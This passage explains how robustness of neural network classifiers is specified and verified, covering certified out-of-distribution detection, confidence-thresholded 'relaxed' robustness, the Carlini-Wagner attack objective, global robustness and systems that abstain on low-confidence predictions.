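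The combined CIFAR-10 classifier had 94.99% accuracy, against 95.01% for ordinary training. With SVHN as the unfamiliar images, its AUC was 98.3% without an attack and was guaranteed to be at least 53.3% under any perturbation of up to 0.01. That guarantee is weak, but networks without one can do far worse. In the same test, the AUC of a network trained with ACET fell from 99.3% to 4.6% under attack.

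AUC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on how many perturbed unfamiliar images would pass a fixed threshold.

Newer detectors don't necessarily come with proofs. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) computes a detection score on many noisy copies of an image. It uses the median score and how much the scores vary, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to be less stable. Under attack, the method's AUC was up to 40 percentage points higher than earlier detectors'. This result comes from particular attacks and doesn't bound what a better attack could achieve.

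### Forbidding only confident errors

Some specifications allow the class to change as long as the wrong class doesn't win by much. The simplest requires, for a chosen κ > 0 and every rival class j,

z_j − z_y < κ

throughout the region. This is the usual margin condition with 0 replaced by −κ, so it remains linear and needs no softmax. Any wrong class must then have a probability below 1 / (1 + exp(−κ)), which is 80% for κ = 1.39.

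The example network satisfies this condition on [−3, 3], where no other class's logit exceeds that of class 1 by more than 1. The network predicts class 2 above x = 2 and class 3 below x = −2, but its confidence in these classes never exceeds 70.5% on this range.

Carlini and Wagner used a similar threshold for an attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). To make a network predict class j, their attack looks for a small perturbation that also minimises

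max(z* − z_j, −κ),

where z* is the largest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0 the search can settle for a tie, while a larger κ pushes it to continue until class j leads every other class by κ. Since y is one of those classes, proving the specification above rules out every such success in the region. A counterexample to the specification is easier to find, because class j only has to lead y by κ and may itself trail a third class.

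One can also set the threshold as a probability. Afzal and colleagues call this relaxed robustness, which is different from Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed top-k robustness. For every x′ in the region, it requires that

argmax z(x′) = y, or the confidence at x′ is below τ.

To make this linear, they again replace the confidence condition with its gap threshold, δ = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). A counterexample is then an input where some class other than y leads all the rest by at least δ. For ten classes, this gives nine groups of nine comparisons, which they pass to the verifier as extra layers.

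With τ = 80%, the verifier proved relaxed robustness for both the horse and the airplane, although neither picture is robust in the ordinary sense. This means every error within 16/255 of these pictures has a confidence below 80%, but some could still have a higher confidence than the errors found, which were at 24.13% and 22.13%.

Afzal and colleagues describe their counterexamples as errors with confidence above the threshold τ, but a gap of δ guarantees only a much lower confidence, as the table shows.

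| Threshold τ | Gap δ | Lowest confidence of a counterexample, K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 30.8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 67.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 91.7% | 9.0% |

At τ = 80% with ten classes, a counterexample is therefore guaranteed to have a confidence of only about 31%. If its confidence is below 80%, the rest of the region could still contain an error with at least 80% confidence. Raising δ to 3.58 would guarantee that every counterexample has at least 80% confidence, but a successful proof would then rule out only errors with at least 97.3% confidence.

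The same idea can apply to a whole network instead of one region. Athavale and colleagues verified a global property that forbids a small perturbation from changing a confident prediction, even to a low-confidence one. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls this too strict and requires two nearby inputs to have the same class only if the network is confident about both. For the example network and a confidence threshold of 75%, the older property holds for perturbations up to about 1.2 and the newer one up to about 2.8. The paper's method handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50 ReLUs, and up to 561 inputs.

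A proof of global robustness for confident predictions is empty if the confidence threshold is so high that no input can reach it. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the lowest threshold at which global robustness holds for networks built from logic gates instead of weighted sums. For the larger perturbations on the Adult census dataset, no input could reach that threshold, so the networks satisfied the property only because there were no confident predictions to check.

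### When a system can tolerate low-confidence errors

Suppose a system acts on a prediction only if its confidence is at least τ. Otherwise it abstains and asks a person, uses another sensor or switches to a safe state. If y is the correct class throughout the region, relaxed robustness with the same τ proves that the system never acts on a wrong class there. The horse and airplane pictures would fail ordinary robustness because of errors with confidence below 80%, but a system with an 80% threshold would abstain on those errors.

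Such a system could abstain whenever the gap between its top two logits is below δ, rather than when its confidence is low. The linear condition would then match the system's behaviour exactly, and every counterexample would be an error that the system acts on.

Abstention has its own drawback, because an attacker can cause it. With an 80% threshold, the system would accept the original horse picture but abstain on the perturbed one. That may be acceptable if a doctor can review a few extra scans, but less so if a car has to stop whenever its classifier abstains. To guarantee that the system keeps answering, a verifier has to prove strong robustness, with τ as the lower limit on the confidence in the correct class.

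Relaxed robustness also doesn't protect against a wrong prediction at the original input. If the network is wrong with 60% confidence, the system abstains, but a label-preserving attack could raise the confidence above 80% and make the system act on the error. Preventing this also requires an upper bound on the confidence in class y.

Tolerating low-confidence errors makes no sense for a system that acts on every prediction. Such a system treats an airplane misclassified as an automobile the same way at 22% confidence as at 99%, so it needs ordinary robustness.

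For such a system, relaxed robustness can even be misleading, since a higher temperature makes it easier to satisfy without correcting any errors. At T = 10, the example network's confidence at x = 10 drops from 99.96% to 55%. The network then satisfies relaxed robustness for τ = 80% on all of [−10, 10], although its predictions have not changed and it still predicts a class other than 1 beyond ±2. A system that abstains below 80% confidence would never answer on this range, so it would make no errors there.

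Afzal and colleagues tested relaxed robustness on MNIST at confidence thresholds from 60% to 95%, but their MNIST networks had less than 57% confidence on every original image. A system using any of those thresholds would have abstained on all of these images even without any perturbation.
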